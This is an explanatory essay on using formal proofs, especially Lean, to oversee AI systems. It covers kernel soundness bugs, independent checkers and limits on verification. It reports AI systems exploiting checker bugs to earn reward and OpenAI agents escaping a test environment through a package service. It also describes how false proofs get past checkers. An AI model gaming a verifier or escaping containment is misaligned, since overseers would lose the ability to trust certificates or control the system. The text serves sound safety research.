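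On the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard estimates that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. He counts 290 theorems with code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) gives a lower figure of 162 machine-verified papers.

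By mid-November, OpenAI had retracted three papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable, since few people had examined either group closely. Buzzard stressed that many of the Lean files had not yet gone through his four tests, though he had no reason to expect failures.

AI systems have also written whole libraries of formal mathematics. *Lean Census* (2026) measured four that together contain about 10.9 million lines. Mathlib, which people wrote over many years, has about 2.4 million. Anthropic and the company Theorem also used Claude to write 180 million lines of proof for security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*).

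Compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed an unusually large machine. A Lean file can also run programs while it compiles, and AI-written code could in theory delete Buzzard's files, so he first isolated the code from the rest of his computer. An overseer who compiles an untrusted proof without isolating it could suffer the harm that the proof is supposed to rule out.

### Four conditions for trusting an accepted proof

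Suppose a checker accepts a proof that a program is safe. Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before we can conclude that the running system is safe:

1. The checker is sound, so it accepts only genuine proofs in its theory.
2. The theory is consistent.
3. The formal definitions capture what people mean by "safe".
4. The mathematical model of the program matches the system that people actually run.

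A theorem of pure mathematics depends on the first three. The proof can't establish any of the four, so an overseer has to find support for them elsewhere.

Kang and Kim argue that relying on these conditions is still a large improvement over relying on tests. Without proofs, people have to trust a new claim about infinitely many cases for each new program. Certificates all rely on the same claim, that the theory is consistent, and logicians have studied such claims for a century. People can also reuse the checker and many of the definitions. They only need to check afresh, for each deployed system, whether the model matches reality.

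### Bugs in the checker

Between 22 July and 10 August 2026, Lean's developers released three updates that fixed bugs in the kernel. Some of these bugs would have let it accept a proof of a contradiction, and therefore of anything.

According to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin discovered the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. An attacker could use it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where easier ways to cheat already existed. For untrusted proofs, Lean's developers recommend a procedure that avoids this problem by checking the finished proof separately with a tool called *comparator*.

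The second bug was more serious because it affected comparator too. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that the kernel accepted. The conjecture is that if we start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve even numbers and replace odd numbers x by 3x + 1, we eventually reach 1. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which quotes de Moura's account, says the developers pushed a fix one hour later.

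Lean's August 2026 release notes list six known or possible soundness bugs, including these two. Two of the six could get a false proof past comparator unless the overseer also ran an outside checker. Kang and Kim report that version 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness issues, which OpenAI had found by having AI systems attack the kernel.

People were finding bugs of this kind before AI systems began to search for them. Rocq, an older proof assistant with a similar theory, also relies on a small kernel. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found, on average, one critical bug in it every year. Such bugs mattered less when proofs came from people who wanted to be right. An AI system rewarded for each accepted proof can also earn reward by exploiting them. De Moura quotes Tao's warning that "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors" and concludes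 that the kernel's soundness is part of the infrastructure of AI safety.

### Several independent checkers

De Moura's main answer is to use several independently written kernels. Anyone can write one and submit it to a public testing site. A false proof then has to pass all of them.

Events in 2026 mostly support this approach. The outside checker nanoda did not have the bug behind the Collatz "disproof". However, according to Lean's notes for the repaired version (2026), a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Kumar demonstrated this with a bug that nanoda's developers had only recently fixed. The two programs had different bugs, although DeMillo and Lipton attribute this failure to "shared architectural blind spots".

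Lean's developers fixed a bug that had let Lean accept a false proof. According to Lean's notes on the bug, a second checker, nanoda, accepted the proof too. The developers believe that a third, lean4lean, was not affected. Two checkers may share a mistake if one follows the other's design, or if both authors misunderstand the same rule. An overseer therefore gains more from a second checker if its design differs from the first's.

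Using more checkers can reduce completeness. If an overseer had required every checker to accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the two that did not support one of its definitions would have delayed acceptance of a true theorem until somebody updated them. Such delays are usually worth accepting for better protection against false theorems.

Researchers can also prove that a checker is correct, as with con-leche. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a Lean checker written in Lean, with correctness proofs for parts of the kernel. The work exposed a soundness bug, which the developers fixed.

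When someone fixes a bug in a checker, an overseer who has kept the certificates can recheck them all without any new work from the prover. This would expose any proof that depended on the bug. But if the overseer has already run a dangerous program because of a false certificate, finding the bug later doesn't undo the damage.

### Contradictory axioms

Nobody has found a contradiction in Lean's theory. The false proofs of 2026 relied on errors in the code that applies the rules, so they give no reason to replace Lean's axioms with weaker ones.

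DeMillo and Lipton recall program verifiers from the 1980s whose axioms for set theory were inconsistent, or were false if an empty set existed. The usual risk now is that a prover adds its own axiom. A proof that assumes its conclusion as an axiom is formally valid, so the overseer must check which axioms each proof depends on, as Sutherland did for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Wrong statements

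Buzzard's incorrect version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which accidentally allows 0, is a valid Lean statement. But it is false, so a sound kernel will never accept a proof of it, and anyone who tries to prove it will probably notice the mistake. A misstatement is more dangerous if it makes the claim true and easy to prove, because the kernel will then accept a proof of the wrong claim.

One source of such errors is the *junk value*. Functions in Lean must return something for every input, so programmers choose a default for inputs where the function has no sensible value. For example, the function that finds the smallest number in a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A theorem about "the smallest number with property P" can then be true in Lean even if no number has the property.

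A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. For example, "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026), which describes an AI-written library, warns about junk values and recommends non-vacuity tests. These tests require a proof that at least one object meets the assumptions.

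Short statements are easy to read, but some statements depend on a lot of code. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard reports that the file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the *sporadic groups*, the exceptional cases on the list.

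He thinks the proof is the best evidence that the statement is correct. If a definition left out one of the sporadic groups, the list would be incomplete, so the theorem would be false and unprovable. This reasoning doesn't work for a definition that is too broad, because the list would still include every group and the theorem would be easier to prove.

AI systems cannot yet reliably judge whether a statement is right. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations matched the textbooks. One Lean user looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find any without a fatal error. Another found that the proved algebraic geometry results were already in Mathlib. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI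 Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) describes a similar problem at Left to Solve, a website that invites people to use AI agents on 45,232 open problems. Press reports credited the site with 2,616 solutions, but reviewers had already classified many machine-accepted submissions as answers to the wrong question.

### Translation from ordinary language

A formal proof often comes with a written version for people to read. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the written version is not necessarily correct just because the kernel accepts the formal proof.

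In one test, ChatGPT received a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, although the polynomial is 1 there. When asked to write the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead produced a correct proof using the factors (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Lean's kernel checks only whether the code proves the theorem, so a prover can repair or replace the written argument.

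Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One step in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding step in Lean uses m + 5, so it proves a weaker result. Another step has a different bound in Lean and a different argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they say readers must still check it. Likewise, an overseer who receives a certificate that a program is safe, along with an explanation of why, must still check the explanation, because it may be wrong even if the certificate is valid.

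They also prove a theorem about the limits of automatic translation. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial p with integer coefficients, in a variable n and at least nine others, and defines N as the smallest n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If p = 0 has a solution for every n, then N does not exist and r is undefined, so a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. The theorem is that no algorithm can determine, for every such polynomial, whether N exists.

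The proof uses the known result that, for any program, one can construct a polynomial p such that p = 0 has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. So N exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. This is the negation of the Π2 claim that the program halts on every input, so even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not decide in general whether N exists. Bastounis and colleagues use more complicated definitions of N to get translation problems with any number of alternating "some"s and "every"s.

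Junk values keep Lean from rejecting the translation when N does not exist. For an example with fewer variables, let p be x + y − n. The equation p = 0 always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so N does not exist. Lean's function for the smallest element still returns 0, which makes r equal to 1, and the kernel accepts the remark.

The theorem rules out a translator that handles every text correctly and always gives a verdict. An overseer can give up completeness, as with the containment of a superintelligence. A translator could require a proof that N exists before using it, and reject the text if no proof is supplied. It would reject some meaningful remarks, but it would never make this mistake. An overseer can also write the safety claim in formal language from the start, so there is nothing to translate. People would still have to judge whether the formal claim expresses what they want.

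### The gap between the model and the machine

Even a correct proof of the right statement can fail to protect a real system. In the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a service that supplied software packages. Kang and Kim point out that the tests were designed as if this service could only fetch packages, although it could also send its own requests. A proof based on the same assumption would have been valid but would not have stopped the agents from escaping.

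Software verified in Lean can have the same weakness. A Hacker News commenter discusses an article reporting two bugs in such software. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which the specification had not ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that supports Lean programs while they run. The proofs assumed the runtime was correct. Neither bug was in the kernel, and neither made any theorem false.

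Researchers can narrow the gap by proving properties of code closer to what the machine runs. Anthropic and Theorem proved their security properties for the compiled code of the 123 libraries, so their results do not depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly. The proofs still depend on a correct description of the processor and of how other programs will use the libraries.

### Why AI-written proofs are so long

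AI-written proofs tend to be much longer than human ones. Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026) summarises a comparison of 192 main theorems proved by OpenAI's agents with those of 51 human-led projects. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about twenty times as long.

The main reason appears to be that AI systems write out arguments in full where people would state a separate lemma and reuse it. According to *Lean Census*, between a quarter and a half of the theorem proofs in each AI-written library contain intermediate claims, compared with 10% to 21% in human-written libraries. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measured how much reusing repeated steps could shorten proofs. OpenAI's proofs had more repetition to remove than Mathlib's, and their existing lemmas removed a smaller share of it.

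Most of this length is probably avoidable. Known lower bounds on proof length apply to special families of formulas, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank by more than 99% within a week. But ordinary maintenance won't remove the excess. In the comparison that Barlark summarises, later editing shortened human proofs by only a few percent over several years, so an overseer who wants short proofs should ask the prover for them.

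A proof that is twenty times as long mainly needs more time and memory for the kernel to check, but the extra length may make it useless to a person trying to learn from it. The same comparison found that both people and AI agents are less likely to build on theorems whose proofs have more written out in full.

### Is a proof that nobody reads worth having?

DeMillo and Lipton think it is not. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. They now apply this argument to OpenAI's manuscripts, which they call "industrial pollution", and make three objections.

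Formal definitions can be wrong. Euler's formula says that the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid satisfy V − E + F = 2. But V − E + F is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame, and 4 for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside. Mathematicians needed about a century to settle on a definition of "solid" that excluded such cases. DeMillo and Lipton are right that a proof checker cannot find the right definition. De Moura agrees that people must still read the formal statement and decide whether it matches what they meant. But this is much less work than reading the whole proof.

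Their second objection is that somebody has to check the checker. They argue that a mathematician must trust the AI model that found the proof, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system. The first two don't need to be trusted, because if the model reasons badly or translates a step incorrectly, the kernel rejects the result unless it happens to be a valid proof anyway. The other three are a real concern, and the bugs of 2026 show that small kernels can be wrong. Running different checkers on different machines reduces the dependence on any one of them, but it cannot remove the need for trust.

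DeMillo and Lipton also warn that one false lemma in a shared library would let people prove anything. They are right, and this is a good reason to recheck libraries after every kernel repair. But their prediction that for "truly interesting theorems" formal provers "will always report *FAILED*" goes too far. Two days after they published it on 18 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepted.

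The third objection is that an unreadable proof shows only that the theorem is true and doesn't help anyone understand why. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a milder version of this point in Proofs and Prompts. He believes claims that Lean has verified, but says this is basically an appeal to authority, and that he doesn't know a result is true until he has convinced himself.

This is a serious objection in mathematics, because mathematicians want ideas that they can use elsewhere. It matters less to an overseer deciding whether to run a program. For that decision, a reliable yes or no is more useful than a convincing explanation that the overseer cannot check.

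## Choosing the checker's strength in advance

Lean's axioms are much stronger than most safety claims require, and a cautious overseer might prefer to trust fewer. To choose the axioms before seeing a proof, the overseer would have to know how strong a theory the claim needs, and there can be no general method for finding this out. But the overseer can first decide what the checker will accept, and then run only programs that come with certificates it accepts.

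### No procedure finds the weakest theory

Take a consistent theory T, such as PA, and the stronger theory T + Con(T). Suppose a procedure W reads any program that T + Con(T) proves safe and reports whether T alone is enough. We can write a program q that does the following:

1. It runs W on q's own code.
2. If W answers "T is enough", q searches for a contradiction in T and deletes its owner's files if it finds one.
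3. If W answers "T is not enough", q stops.

T + Con(T) proves q safe, because q deletes files only after finding a contradiction in T. So W has to give an answer about q, and either answer is wrong. If W answers "T is enough", T can prove that W gives this answer by repeating the calculation. A proof in T that q is safe would then yield a proof of Con(T), which Gödel's second theorem rules out. If W answers "T is not enough", q stops without deleting anything, and a record of that run gives a proof in T that q is safe.

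So nobody can automate the choice between even two theories. A search through the proofs of both will eventually find a proof of the claim if either theory has one, but it will never show that the weaker theory has none. Logicians have to prove that separately for each claim, as they do with reversals in reverse mathematics. If the overseer also limits proof length, checking every string up to the limit would settle the question, but the number of strings grows exponentially with the limit.

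We can always answer trivially by adding the safety claim itself to T as an axiom. This is the weakest extension of T that proves the claim, but it gives no reason to believe the claim.

### Limits based on length

Pérez-Acle's program that searches for its own certificate is only a fixed amount longer than the checker it defeats. A sound checker n bits long therefore misses some safe program of about n bits. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters. Each program was 938 to 949 characters longer than its checker, which did not certify it. None of the programs performed the forbidden act in 100,000 steps.

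The theorem assumes programs can refer to their own code and run without a time limit. It hardly affects systems anyone would want to build, because the program it constructs does nothing useful. An attacker might submit such a program, but the checker would not approve it.

A checker's length is also a poor guide to its strength. The axioms of PA and ZFC each fit on a page, so checkers for the two theories are about equally long, although ZFC proves many more programs safe.

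In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) looks at the complexity of the behaviour instead. He writes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must obey as a single string x. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. He proves that for any sound theory T and any large enough n, T cannot prove "x complies with the policy and K(x) > n" for any x.

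To see why, consider a program that searches the proofs of T for a statement of this form and outputs the x in that statement. The program consists of a fixed part plus about log n bits to store n. For large n it is shorter than n bits, so if it finds such a statement, K(x) is less than n and T has proved something false.

Hasan also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed fraction of all strings comply, so some compliant strings are very complex. He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above any given complexity, but this doesn't follow. The only obstacle is proving that a string x has complexity above n, written K(x) > n. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that theories cannot prove this for large n, but an overseer doesn't need to. Suppose the policy is that a car must brake whenever the first bit of its sensor data is 1. The checker can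 read that bit and the car's action, and certify every compliant case, however random the rest of the data is.

Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof to each output. But this would not avoid the limit if the limit were real, because his definition of a verifier already allows a separate proof for each case.

### Time limits

A checker can always decide whether a program performs a forbidden act within N steps by running it for N steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the act does no harm. The Ethereum blockchain, for example, sets such a limit on the computation each transaction may use.

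Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. For any such checker, he constructs a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answered early, the program would have time to make the answer wrong. The program's length is only about log₂ N bits plus a fixed amount, so a short program can make the checker run for 2⁵⁰ steps.

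He tried this on eight checkers, with limits (N) from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran the program for all N steps was right. One that stopped after N/2 steps was wrong at every limit, because the program it was checking performed the act at step N/2 + 3.

A similar argument applies to memory. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it runs for 2ᵐ steps without performing the act, it has repeated a state and will never perform it. But a checker that is right about all such programs needs roughly m bits of memory itself. Both results apply only to checkers that must give a verdict on every program. A checker that may decline to approve a program can be much smaller and faster than the programs it approves, so the results don't prove that a weak checker cannot oversee a strong system.

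Ordinary programs are rarely this hard to check. Among the longest of Pérez-Acle's 2.2 million random programs, a 16-step test missed only 2.9% of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. At every program length, at least half of the unsafe programs performed the act within six steps. But for any fixed test, the errors return as programs get longer. A program that performs the act if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture passed a million-step test, which is almost no evidence about whether it is safe.

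### Approving enough programs

An overseer doesn't need a verdict on every program. Some programs must be allowed, because people depend on them, and some must be refused. The overseer can treat the rest either way. Let O be the programs the overseer must allow and P all the programs that comply with the rule. Pérez-Acle's admission theorem concerns the set A of programs that the checker approves, which has to satisfy

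O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A checker that always reaches a verdict can accept every program in O and none outside P exactly when some decidable set A contains O and is contained in P. If the checker may never reach a verdict on some programs, A only needs to be a set whose members a machine can list. When O contains every safe program, no such set exists. When O contains only programs that load a number and return it, the task is trivial, because a checker can recognise them from their text.

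Linux uses this approach for programs that users want to run inside its kernel. The eBPF verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe, and programmers have to rewrite any safe code it rejects.

How many safe programs the checker rejects depends on how crude the set A is. Pérez-Acle examined every machine of a simple kind with three to five states. The rule "approve a machine if it has no instruction for the forbidden act" admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. More careful methods, applied to the 483,641 shortest programs in another language, certified 98.2% of them as safe without error. For confidentiality, they certified 42.6% of the programs whose status he could determine.

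### An invariant as a certificate

Suppose an AI model makes purchases for a company and must never spend more than £100. A small program keeps two whole numbers, the amount spent, s, and the amount reserved, r. Both start at 0. At each step the model chooses a positive whole number a and one of three actions:

- **Reserve:** if s + r + a ≤ 100, add a to r.
- **Pay:** if a ≤ r, subtract a from r and add it to s.
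- **Cancel:** if a ≤ r, subtract a from r.

The program ignores any request that fails its condition. We want to prove that s ≤ 100 always holds. We cannot use s ≤ 100 as the invariant, because a step can start in a state where it holds and end in one where it doesn't. If s were 100 and r were 50, paying 50 would raise s to 150. The program never reaches that starting state, but the condition s ≤ 100 does not exclude it.

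The stronger condition s + r ≤ 100 and r ≥ 0 works. It holds at the start. Reserving keeps the sum within 100 because the program checks the limit first. Paying leaves the sum unchanged, cancelling lowers it, and neither can make r negative. Since r is at least 0, the condition implies s ≤ 100. Computer scientists call such an invariant *inductive*.

The certificate is one line long, and the checker only has to verify five claims about sums and inequalities. An algorithm can decide all claims of this kind, so the overseer needs no strong axioms. The proof covers every possible sequence of requests, so the model can be a neural network of any size, or even malicious, as long as it can spend money only through this program.

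An overseer who accepts only invariants written with sums and inequalities knows in advance how strong the checker must be. The overseer can also set limits on the length of a certificate and the time for checking it. If an important program has no certificate within these limits and its supplier cannot redesign it, the overseer can consider adding one specific axiom for it.

### Proof-carrying code

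George Necula developed this idea in the 1990s as *proof-carrying code*. The person who will run a program publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver's checker works out from the code what the proof has to establish, then checks the proof. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the program or how. If somebody alters the code on the way, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still obeys the policy.

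Necula used the method for modest properties, such as type safety, which rules out certain misuses of data. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to extend it to powerful AI. Their plan has four parts: discovering the algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, generating the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. AI systems would do most of this, but people would still be responsible for the specification. Special hardware would run only code that had a proof, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would operate only with proofs of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only this approach can guarantee control, because however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible".

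Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of methods. Each has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which says which outcomes are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof or a bound on the probability of harm, and the world model need not describe everything.

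The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The programme's plans have changed since it began. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, expected people to eventually be able to model "the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that ARIA had cancelled the programme's machine-learning arm because ordinary AI models were likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA would instead extend the programme's modelling and proof tools, first meant for physical control systems, to areas such as software and hardware verification. He suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration.

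His successor as director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that the £18 million set aside for machine learning had gone to tools for modelling and proof. She also thought a timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is applying its tools to cybersecurity first and is due to end in late 2027.

The best results so far are in software and hardware. A US military research programme showed that verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. Such proofs now take far less effort with AI, as Anthropic and Theorem showed with their 123 libraries. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that a specialist in formal methods used AI agents to build and verify a whole system, from the application to the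 chip design, in five weeks. It doesn't claim that others could do the same.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly accept that proofs can improve software, but doubt that proofs can guarantee much about the physical world. Andrew Dickson uses the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had formally verified that its software would run correctly, but nobody had proved that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson argues that proofs about physical systems will cover only simplified and uncertain models of those systems. He adds that a useful model would need detailed data about the starting state of the world.

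Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather analyse specific threats directly. He also considers the weights of large neural networks far too complicated to verify, and expects that software written without neural networks will often be unable to compete with them.

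*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, it may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Logicians call such a model a *sound over-approximation*, because it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps more. It doesn't need complete data about the starting state. Martinez Suñe adds that the guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of a proof that failure is impossible.

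Ammann also proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup controller if observations don't match the model. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup could still recover from wherever the main controller takes the system in the next few steps. A commenter on Ammann's post called the hope of useful over-approximations "risible" and objected that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second point is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong. But monitoring helps only if it detects the error while there is still time to recover.

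The disagreement is clearest over DNA synthesis. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann suggests a narrower test for viruses, which would compare each protein that the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the sequence only if no pair could let the virus enter a cell. Like most sound but incomplete checkers, this test would reject some acceptable cases, including some useful gene therapies. It is much more realistic than simulating a human body, but Ammann admits that it is beyond current abilities. Because it tests only for infection, it could also approve a gene for a poison.

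Specifications are a problem even when the whole system is software. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal specifications usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. A proof based on a mistranslation could give false assurance. Monitoring agents as they run was the only method in the survey with demonstrated use in production, and it gives guarantees for only one or a few steps ahead.

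Ammann accepts that the approach suits areas that science understands well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots. Another commenter asked how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it. Nobody has yet produced either. Stronger axioms would not help, because the checker would still have no formal claim to check.
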